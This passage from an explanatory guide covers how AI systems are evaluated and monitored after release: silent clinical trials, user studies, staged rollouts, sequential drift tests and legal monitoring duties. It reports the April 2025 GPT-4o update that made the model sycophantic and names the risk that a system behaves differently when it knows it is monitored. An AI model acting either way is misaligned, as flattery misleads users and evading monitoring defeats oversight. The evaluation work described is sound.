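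4. The team compared the scores with the outcomes, by week, by type of patient and by where the patient was in the hospital.

This is also a time hold-out, since the test began about ten months after the last training data. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition used for training, and 0.85 and 0.94 under the other two. The researchers found no decline over the study period.

A silent trial uses the real mix of patients, so the team can see which patients account for a good average score. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, most of whom are easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but staff would have had to assess almost nine flagged patients for each real case. A hospital can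 use that ratio to help decide whether it has enough nurses to answer the alerts.

A model can also look accurate because its scores come after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered tests, and the orders raise the score. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but a second measure, which gives more weight to the accuracy of alerts, rose. Dropping the scores that came after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference.

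In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed silent scores from 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using the version of the model without local retraining. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each true one when judged once per patient, but had an AUROC of 0.62 and gave 24 when judged on predictions made throughout the stay.

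The per-patient method makes the model look better than it is. For a patient who develops sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores false alarms from earlier days. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays are usually short, which leaves little time for a false alarm. In practice, a nurse gets the alerts one at a time and doesn't know which patients will develop sepsis.

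Tuttle and colleagues then assumed that each alert would mute further alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals allow. The AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been useful.

Such a calculation can show what a muting rule would do, but not how often nurses would mute an alert or whether they would examine the patient when one appeared. Staff don't see the model's scores in a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether the model changes anyone's care or whether staff come to trust it too much.

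Hiding the scores has an advantage, however, because the model can't influence the outcomes used to judge it. In the four-system study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, clinicians saw the new version's alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model could help create the cases it seemed to predict. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts.

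### The same prompts in people's own accounts

A chatbot can answer the same question differently for different people, because many products draw on a user's earlier conversations. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to paste prompts into their own accounts and send back the replies. They compared these with replies from repeated API calls without user history to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

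Nine of the 13 prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films or restaurants. Replies to all nine varied more between people's accounts than between API calls. When asked to recommend companies, the model named Tesla in 93% of replies through the API and 35% of those to real users. On one four-option medical knowledge question, the model gave all four answers across users, including some it never gave through the API.

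The researchers also simulated users by adding an old conversation or an invented personal profile before each of 514 benchmark questions. Scores for ten simulated users differed by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini's score for every simulated user was lower than any of its scores from the API without a history.

The study gives a good reason to test with real accounts, but it doesn't show how much accuracy typically changes. Only four prompts came from benchmarks, and the researchers chose them because the answers already varied through the API. Both models are old. The app and the API also differed in more than the user's history, since an app has its own system prompt and features. Participants pasted the researchers' prompts, so the study doesn't cover how people phrase their own questions.

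The shop could run a similar test if its assistant can read customers' order histories. The shop might ask 50 customers to send the same 20 questions from their accounts, then have reviewers grade each reply against the customer's real orders. A test from an account with no orders would miss a reply that was right in general but wrong for a customer whose return period had ended.

### When people make the final decision

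The trial by Bean and colleagues went further by measuring what people decided. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home.

The models alone were far better at naming a relevant condition than people using them were. The gap was smaller for choosing the right response, where the models alone scored 56.3% on average and people using them scored below 44.2%. People in the control group, who used their normal sources, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and did about as well at choosing a response.

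The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out important information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to divide the gap into steps:

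| What the evaluators grade | Accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a doctor's full description | 95% | |
| Its answer to a single message from a member of the public | 83% | 12 points |
| Its answers in a full conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| The person's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

A team can measure the first two drops by collecting conversations and grading the replies. Measuring the last drop requires a study with people, because it depends on what they do after reading the replies. About half of the gap would therefore have remained even if the benchmark had used realistic conversations. How the rest divides between the first two steps depends on which one the researchers change first.

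The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than the models at separating right suggestions from wrong ones. The last 30 points are therefore not only due to people ignoring good advice. A model with the same medical knowledge might do better if it gave one clear recommendation.

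Tests without human users didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results varied less and were only weakly related to those of the real people.

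However, the participants only imagined having the symptoms they read about. A real patient can notice a new symptom and may take more care over the answer. A newer model that asks better questions might also recover much of the missing information, but finding out how much would require another trial.

### Code that passes its tests

Experts can reveal a similar gap by judging whether they would use an output. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, counts an AI agent's change to a program as correct if the program then passes a set of automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, showed such changes to maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, and asked whether they would accept them.

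The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency among reviewers, who also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Code can pass the tests and still be hard to read, break something the tests don't cover, or ignore the project's conventions.

The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human programmers, couldn't revise their work after a review. The result therefore shows that the automated score overstated how much of the code was ready to use, not that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. The shop can run a similar check by asking reviewers whether they would have sent each reply to the customer, as well as whether it is correct.

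### A trial in working clinics

Good advice may still make little difference to results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. The model commented on the officers' notes as they wrote them. The researchers randomised the 103 officers, not the patients, because an officer who had learned from the model's advice would still know it when treating the next patient.

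Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers who had the model. But the trial found no clear difference in its main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

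The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the other. The trial can rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths would probably have taken more than 100,000 patients.

The officers' responses may be part of the explanation. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. A silent trial could have measured the quality of the warnings but not how often officers followed them.

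Randomising officers also makes the evidence weaker than the number of patients suggests, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. With m patients per officer and a share ρ of the variation lying between officers, the effective number of patients is:

effective number = number of patients / [ 1 + (m − 1) × ρ ]

The main analysis covered 9,347 patients, or about 91 per officer. If ρ were just 0.01, they would provide as much information as about 4,900 independent patients.

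### What a user trial must state

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system. It also offers a template for the conclusion, which has to name the people and the task, the kind of access, the size of the effect with its interval, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. The shop's could read:

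> Among customers who opened a billing dispute on the website in February 2027, access to the support assistant (20 October release) raised the share of disputes resolved within 48 hours by 5 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 8.5) compared with the existing web form. Extending this result to phone customers or later releases would require more evidence.

Evaluators can easily overlook what the assistant is being compared with. An assistant that resolves 75% of disputes is better than a form that resolves 70%, but worse than staff who resolve 90%. The measured outcome also has to be one the shop cares about. A conversation might be shorter because the assistant solved the problem or because the customer gave up.

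Other guidelines address problems particular to AI trials. People in the control group may use a chatbot anyway, or hear its advice from a colleague. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the model. The company that runs the model may update it during the trial, so researchers should use one fixed version throughout. They should also record how experienced participants are with AI, and publish their analysis plan before they collect data.

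The guidelines call for stronger evidence than usual for new claims, with a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% of disputes resolved, the shop would then need about 2,100 customers in each group instead of about 1,250. The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that other people will build on. For a decision about one shop's assistant, where missing a real improvement also does harm, the effect and its interval are more useful than either threshold.

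The framework is new, and its authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following it leads to better studies. It covers only randomised trials, so it is little help in deciding whether a team needs one.

### When a cheaper check is enough

*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a later article by the researchers who divided up the gap in the medical trial, recommends working in stages. A team first lists how its test differs from deployment, then collects real conversations and measures how much each difference matters. It studies people's decisions only once the system does well on those conversations. If the shop's assistant misstates the refund policy in a third of real conversations, the shop should fix that before paying for a trial.

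Grading the output is enough when nobody has to act on it. If a classifier sends each message straight to a department, for example, testers only need to measure its accuracy on a sample of live messages. A silent trial can supply that sample without putting customers at risk.

Watching a few people use the system is an easy way to find problems, but it gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. If a problem affects one customer in ten, there is about a 96% chance that it affects at least one of 30 randomly chosen customers. The 30 transcripts in the medical study were enough to show that people leave out symptoms. But if 3 of 30 customers have a problem, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

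A small update may not need a new trial if the shop has already run one and customers would use the new version in much the same way. Rewording the assistant's greeting probably wouldn't require a new trial, but having it ask for an order number before it answers would, because some customers will give up.

A trial is worth its cost when people have to interpret the advice and a wrong decision could do serious harm, as with medical symptoms. A trial may also be cheap for an online shop, which can give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its customers in the first month and use its existing records to compare how many disputes each half has to reopen.

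## Monitoring performance after release

Random assignment can also limit the harm from a bad update if the shop first gives the update to far fewer than half of its customers. The shop has to keep measuring performance after the release, partly because the product changes and partly because of *drift*, which is distribution shift that develops after release.

### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, a team sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases the share only if the results are good enough. The shop could start with 1% of customers, then move to 5%, 25% and everyone, staying at each stage for at least a week to cover weekdays and weekends. It should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that nobody gets a different assistant each time they write.

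Customers who still have the old version are the comparison group. Both groups write on the same days, so a courier strike affects both. If the shop compared the new version's first week with the old version's last week, it couldn't tell the effect of the update from the effect of the strike.

The shop should also decide in advance when it will go back to the old version, because people find it harder to withdraw an update once they have announced it. It might go back if any of these happens:

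- The assistant shows a customer someone else's details, even once.
- Accuracy on graded conversations is at least 3 points below the old version's, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.
- The share of conversations that customers reopen within seven days rises by more than a fifth.

Operators also need to be able to return to the old version. If the new version stores customer records in a new format, the old version may not be able to read them.

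A small first stage exposes fewer customers to failures, but it also gives the shop less to learn from. If the shop sends 100,000 replies a month, a 1% stage produces only 1,000 of them, which would probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because it had made the model *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each check had found before the release:

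| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| Randomised comparison with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

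Adding more users to the comparison probably wouldn't have helped, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between replies, and usage patterns, and people often like replies that agree with them. The update had also added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training as a reward, so the comparison partly measured what the training had encouraged. A measure independent of users' approval, such as how often the model endorses plans that reviewers consider reckless, would have been a better check.

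The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people were exposed for several days despite the quick withdrawal.

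OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when user comparisons looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. Volunteers could report problems that no metric covers, though they might be less typical than randomly chosen users.

### What to track

A team can monitor inputs, outputs, verified outcomes and complaints. These arrive at different times, and each can be misleading in a different way.

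| Signal | Example from the shop | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Topic, language, length | None | Can shift harmlessly, or stay the same while the right answers change |
| Outputs | Refunds approved, chats passed to staff | None | Don't show whether a reply was right |
| Verified outcomes | Reviewers' grades, reopened disputes | Days to months | Often cover few or untypical cases |
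| Complaints | Low ratings, emails to staff | Hours to weeks | Come only from people who noticed a problem and reported it |

Engineers often monitor inputs because outcomes arrive too late, although Leest and colleagues note that input drift is only weakly correlated with loss of performance. An alarm about inputs is therefore a good reason to grade some recent conversations, but it is not enough reason on its own to withdraw the assistant. The shop can then use those grades to estimate how much each cause contributed to a fall in accuracy.

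Delay can also make recent results look too good. Suppose customers reopen 10% of disputes within 30 days, but only 4% within the first seven. If the shop counts all disputes reopened so far, last week's conversations will look better than last month's even if performance hasn't changed. It should compare conversations at the same age, for example by counting only disputes that customers reopened within seven days.

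The number of complaints depends on how easy it is to complain as well as on how often the assistant is wrong. If 10% of customers who get a wrong answer complain, an error rate of 16.5% produces 1.65 complaints per 100 conversations. A more visible feedback button might raise the 10% to 20%, which would double the complaints with no change in accuracy. Customers who believe a wrong answer won't complain about it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a practitioner's warning that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

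Grading a random sample of conversations avoids most of these biases, so the shop should do it regularly, even when the other signals look normal. An LLM judge can reduce the cost if people keep grading new conversations to correct its scores.

### How many labels it takes to notice a fall

Suppose the shop knows that its assistant has been 83.5% accurate and wants to notice if accuracy falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₀ = 0.835 and p₁ = 0.80, the number of conversations to grade is:

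n = [ 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₀ − p₁)² ≈ 920

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. This treats the 83.5% as exact. If the shop instead compares a sample from one period with a sample from another, both contain random error. With p̄ as the average of p₀ and p₁, it needs this many from each period:

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₀ − p₁)² ≈ 1,900

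The second formula also applies to a staged release that compares the old and new versions. Grading 920 conversations at five minutes each takes about 77 hours, and grading 1,900 takes about 160, so the shop would need a large team to repeat either check every week.

Monitoring one kind of question can require far fewer graded conversations. With a known baseline, the shop needs about 320 graded conversations to detect the fall in overall accuracy from 83.5% to 77.5% after the new refund policy. It needs only about 36 graded billing disputes to detect the fall in accuracy on those disputes from 80% to 60%, and it would find that many in 120 random conversations. But the shop would have to choose the right kind of question in advance or test many kinds, and testing many kinds produces more false alarms.

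### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

If the shop tests 20 metrics every day and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, it gets an average of one false alarm a day when nothing has changed. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 64%.

Using a single metric only delays false alarms. If a team tests fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90. Some teams instead repeat the test on all the data collected so far. The chance then rises more slowly, but Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm, even when the model is stable.

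The simplest remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of planned checks, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does. With 12 weekly checks and a total error rate of 5%, each check gets about 0.4%. The shop then needs nearly twice as many labels at each check to keep the same power. It also has to know the number of checks in advance, and tracking 20 metrics over 12 weeks would require 240 checks.

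### Tests that allow continuous checking

A *sequential test* limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the team checks the results. One way to build such a test is as a series of bets, and *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains its monitor this way. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the bettor can't expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence that something has changed.

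For the shop, the claim is that the error rate is at most 16.5%. The bettor thinks it has risen to 22.5% and puts all the money on each graded conversation:

| Result | Multiply the money by |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.225 / 0.165 ≈ 1.36 |
| Correct | 0.775 / 0.835 ≈ 0.93 |

If the error rate is still 16.5%, the average multiplier is 0.165 × 1.36 + 0.835 × 0.93 = 1, so the bet is fair. A result called Ville's inequality then limits how lucky the bettor can be:

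chance that the money ever reaches c times its starting amount ≤ 1/c

If the shop raises an alarm when 1 unit has grown to 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds whether the shop checks after every conversation or once a month, and the shop doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop checking.

If the error rate is 22.5% from the start, the money reaches 20 after about 250 graded conversations on average. But if the rate stays at 16.5% for the first 500 conversations and then rises, the bettor will typically have less than 0.005 units left by then and would need about 710 more conversations to reach 20. The shop could start a new test each month to avoid this, but it would have to divide the 5% among the tests to keep the same overall limit.

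Researchers have built more flexible versions of this approach. Farran tests whether a model's predicted probabilities still match what happens, and also estimates when a change began. On a standard set of simulated changes, the method detected about as many as the best alternatives, but it took much longer when the change affected only some kinds of input. Prinster and colleagues run one test on the inputs alone and another on how unusual the outcomes are for the model. If the inputs shift mildly, the second test adjusts its weights to the new mix instead of raising an alarm. If only the second test detects a change, the right answers have probably changed. The second test still has to wait for the outcomes.

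### Monitoring with a few labels and many automatic ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine sequential testing with prediction-powered inference. At each step, their monitor takes a few cases with verified labels and many cases with labels from another model. It uses the verified ones to correct the model's errors, then updates its estimate of the average loss since release. It raises an alarm when:

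lower bound on average loss since release > upper bound on normal loss + tolerance

The lower bound allows for continuous checking, and the tolerance prevents alarms about drops in performance too small to matter. An inaccurate labelling model makes the monitor slower to detect a drop but doesn't affect the guarantee on false alarms.

Researchers tested a monitoring method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step had one verified label and 15 automatic ones. At step 200, they switched to harder questions, which a larger model had also got wrong. The true average loss passed the allowed limit at step 280.

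| Monitor | Alarm at about step | Delay after the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verified labels only | 530 | 250 steps |
| Verified and automatic labels | 500 | 220 steps |

The automatic labels shortened the delay by about 12%. A better labelling model shortened it further, with the alarm coming at step 450 on average for GPT-4.1 and step 509 for the weakest model. In a separate test on images with added noise, the loss passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised its alarm at about step 760 and the one with verified labels at about step 800, while a monitor without any verified labels raised none during the experiment. False alarms in the language-model test stayed below the target rate.

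These delays are fairly long for a sudden, severe change. By default, the experiments allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a shop that wanted 5% would have to wait longer. The monitor is slow partly because it averages the loss over the whole period since release. If the shop's error rate stayed at 16.5% for 200 days and then rose to 22.5%, the average since release would take another 280 days to reach 20%. An average over the last few weeks would react sooner, but it would use fewer labels.

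### Faults that evaluations missed at Anthropic

A sequential test can only detect what its inputs and grades reveal. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in August and September 2025 that made replies from its Claude models worse for some users, although the models themselves hadn't changed:

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to those servers, and in the worst hour the share reached 16%.
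- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes gave high probabilities to very unlikely words or characters, so an English reply could contain Thai.
- **A compiler fault.** A software update exposed a hidden fault that sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. It depended on such details as how many requests the hardware processed together, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

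Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its normal checks included benchmarks, trials by engineers and initial releases to small groups. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

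An average score is a weak way to detect a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Even if accuracy on those requests fell by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points. The shop would need to grade about 68,000 conversations to detect a drop from 83.5% to 83.1%. Grouping results by server would make the fault much easier to find, because almost all of the loss would be in one group.

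The average also understated how many people had a bad experience. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the first fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people got repeated poor replies while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a faulty setup from a working one, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, which is sensible because their reports had helped its engineers isolate the faults.

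### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A hospital model can appear to get worse because staff act on its predictions. Suppose a model predicts which patients will deteriorate within a day, and the hospital first runs it in a silent trial. Out of 1,000 patients, the model flags 100. Of those, 40 deteriorate, as do 20 of the other 900. The hospital then shows the alerts to nurses, who treat flagged patients early and prevent half of the deteriorations in that group, so the share of flagged patients who deteriorate falls from 40% to 20%.

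| | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Deteriorations that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Alerts in use | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Both measures fall, although the model makes the same predictions and 20 fewer patients deteriorate. A drift alarm on either measure would go off. If the hospital retrained the model on the new records, the model would learn to underestimate the risk that patients like these face without treatment, and it might stop flagging them.

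*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites an argument by van Amsterdam and colleagues that an effective model should change the world, so the resulting shift can be a sign of success. But acting on a prediction can also make a bad model look good. If doctors withhold intensive care from patients a model predicts will die, more of them will die, and the model will seem accurate.

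The cleanest solution is to hide the alerts for a random group of patients. The outcomes in that group show how accurate the model is without the nurses' response, and the difference between the groups shows whether the alerts help. This is ethical only while the hospital doesn't know whether the alerts help. It also takes a long time, because a hospital that hid alerts for a tenth of its patients would need about 9,200 patients in all to measure the 40% to within 10 points.

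A hospital that can't hide alerts could introduce them one ward at a time, in random order, and compare the wards that have them with those that don't yet. It should also record what staff did after each alert. These records can show whether a fall in measured accuracy coincided with a change in how often nurses responded, though they can't show what would have happened without treatment.

### What drug safety reports can show

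For decades, drug regulators have monitored products in use. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has a certain reaction, then by the rule of three, its true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. After approval, regulators therefore collect *spontaneous reports*, in which doctors, patients and companies describe reactions they suspect a drug caused.

These reports are most useful for reactions that are severe, rare in people who don't take the drug, and quick to appear. A handful of reports of an unusual liver failure can be enough to start an investigation. A slight increase in older patients' risk of heart attack is much harder to detect this way, because many of them would have had heart attacks without the drug and few doctors would suspect it.

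To find unusual patterns, analysts compare a drug's reports with those for other drugs. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, as do 1,000 of the 200,000 reports about other drugs:

proportional reporting ratio = (20 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

Liver failure makes up four times as large a share of the new drug's reports. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. The ratio would also be high if the drug caused few other reactions that people reported, or if patients took it for a disease that damages the liver.

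The reports can't be used to calculate a rate because they don't show how many people had the reaction or how many took the drug. Doctors and patients don't report most suspected reactions, and publicity can raise the share they do report. The 20 reports would mean 40 cases if they reported half of them, or 200 if they reported a tenth. With a million users, the rate would be 4 or 20 cases per 100,000. Some reports are also duplicates, and some describe reactions that the drug didn't cause.

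The complaints the shop receives have most of the same faults. But the shop logs every conversation, so it knows how many customers were at risk and can grade a random sample to estimate how often failures occur. It can also use one complaint to search the logs for similar unreported cases. Drug regulators similarly follow up suspicious patterns in health records that cover a known population. A developer that lets people download its model has neither the logs nor a count of users, so it depends on reports much as a drug regulator does.

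### Unsolved problems in monitoring

The March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published as AI 800-4, is a survey of what practitioners find difficult. It draws on three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies, and on 87 papers. The problems that bear most directly on performance include:

- **Baselines.** Many teams haven't recorded how well a system worked at first, or decided how large a change should lead to action.
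- **Labels.** Verified answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.
- **Standards.** Practitioners have no agreed guidance on what to measure, or on what to do once they find an anomaly.
- **Logs.** One product may run on many separate systems, each with its own records, and keeping more of these records can threaten users' privacy.
- **Incidents.** Companies have little incentive to share their failures, and each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. The incidents that get counted also depend heavily on news coverage.
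- **Deception.** A system might behave differently when it can tell that someone is monitoring it.

NIST's list of open questions also includes how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones. Sequential tests and prediction-powered inference partly answer these questions. It is harder to decide how many labels to buy and who should pay for them, because that depends on how much harm an undetected failure could do.

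Rao and colleagues collected opinions and didn't test any methods, so their list is better evidence of where practitioners struggle than of which problems lack a solution. Much of the list concerns organisation rather than statistics. For example, a team can calculate that it needs 920 labels but have no reviewers to produce them, or it can find a fault when nobody has the authority to withdraw the product.

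### Legal duties to monitor

US reporting rules for medical devices also cover AI devices. A manufacturer must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days.

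Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for manufacturers have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires them to collect feedback and handle complaints. The FDA can also order a study of certain devices after they go on sale. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers get advance approval for a plan of future changes. If they follow the plan, they can update an AI device without a new application each time.

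None of this creates a general duty to keep measuring a device's accuracy. The reports also share the weaknesses of spontaneous drug reports, and AI may make those weaknesses worse. Staff can see that a pump has stopped, but if a sepsis model fails to flag a patient who then dies, they may blame the disease and report nothing.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A shop's support assistant would not usually count as high-risk.

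The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers also no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

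The date for Article 72 is less clear. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) specifies that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. The later dates are probably the ones that matter in practice, because Section 1 of Chapter III defines high-risk systems. Until that section applies, it is hard to see which systems Article 72 could cover.

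Even then, many systems will be exempt. According to Legal 500, the Act will generally cover a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. In 2029, a private employer could therefore still be using a hiring model that its provider has never had to monitor under Article 72.
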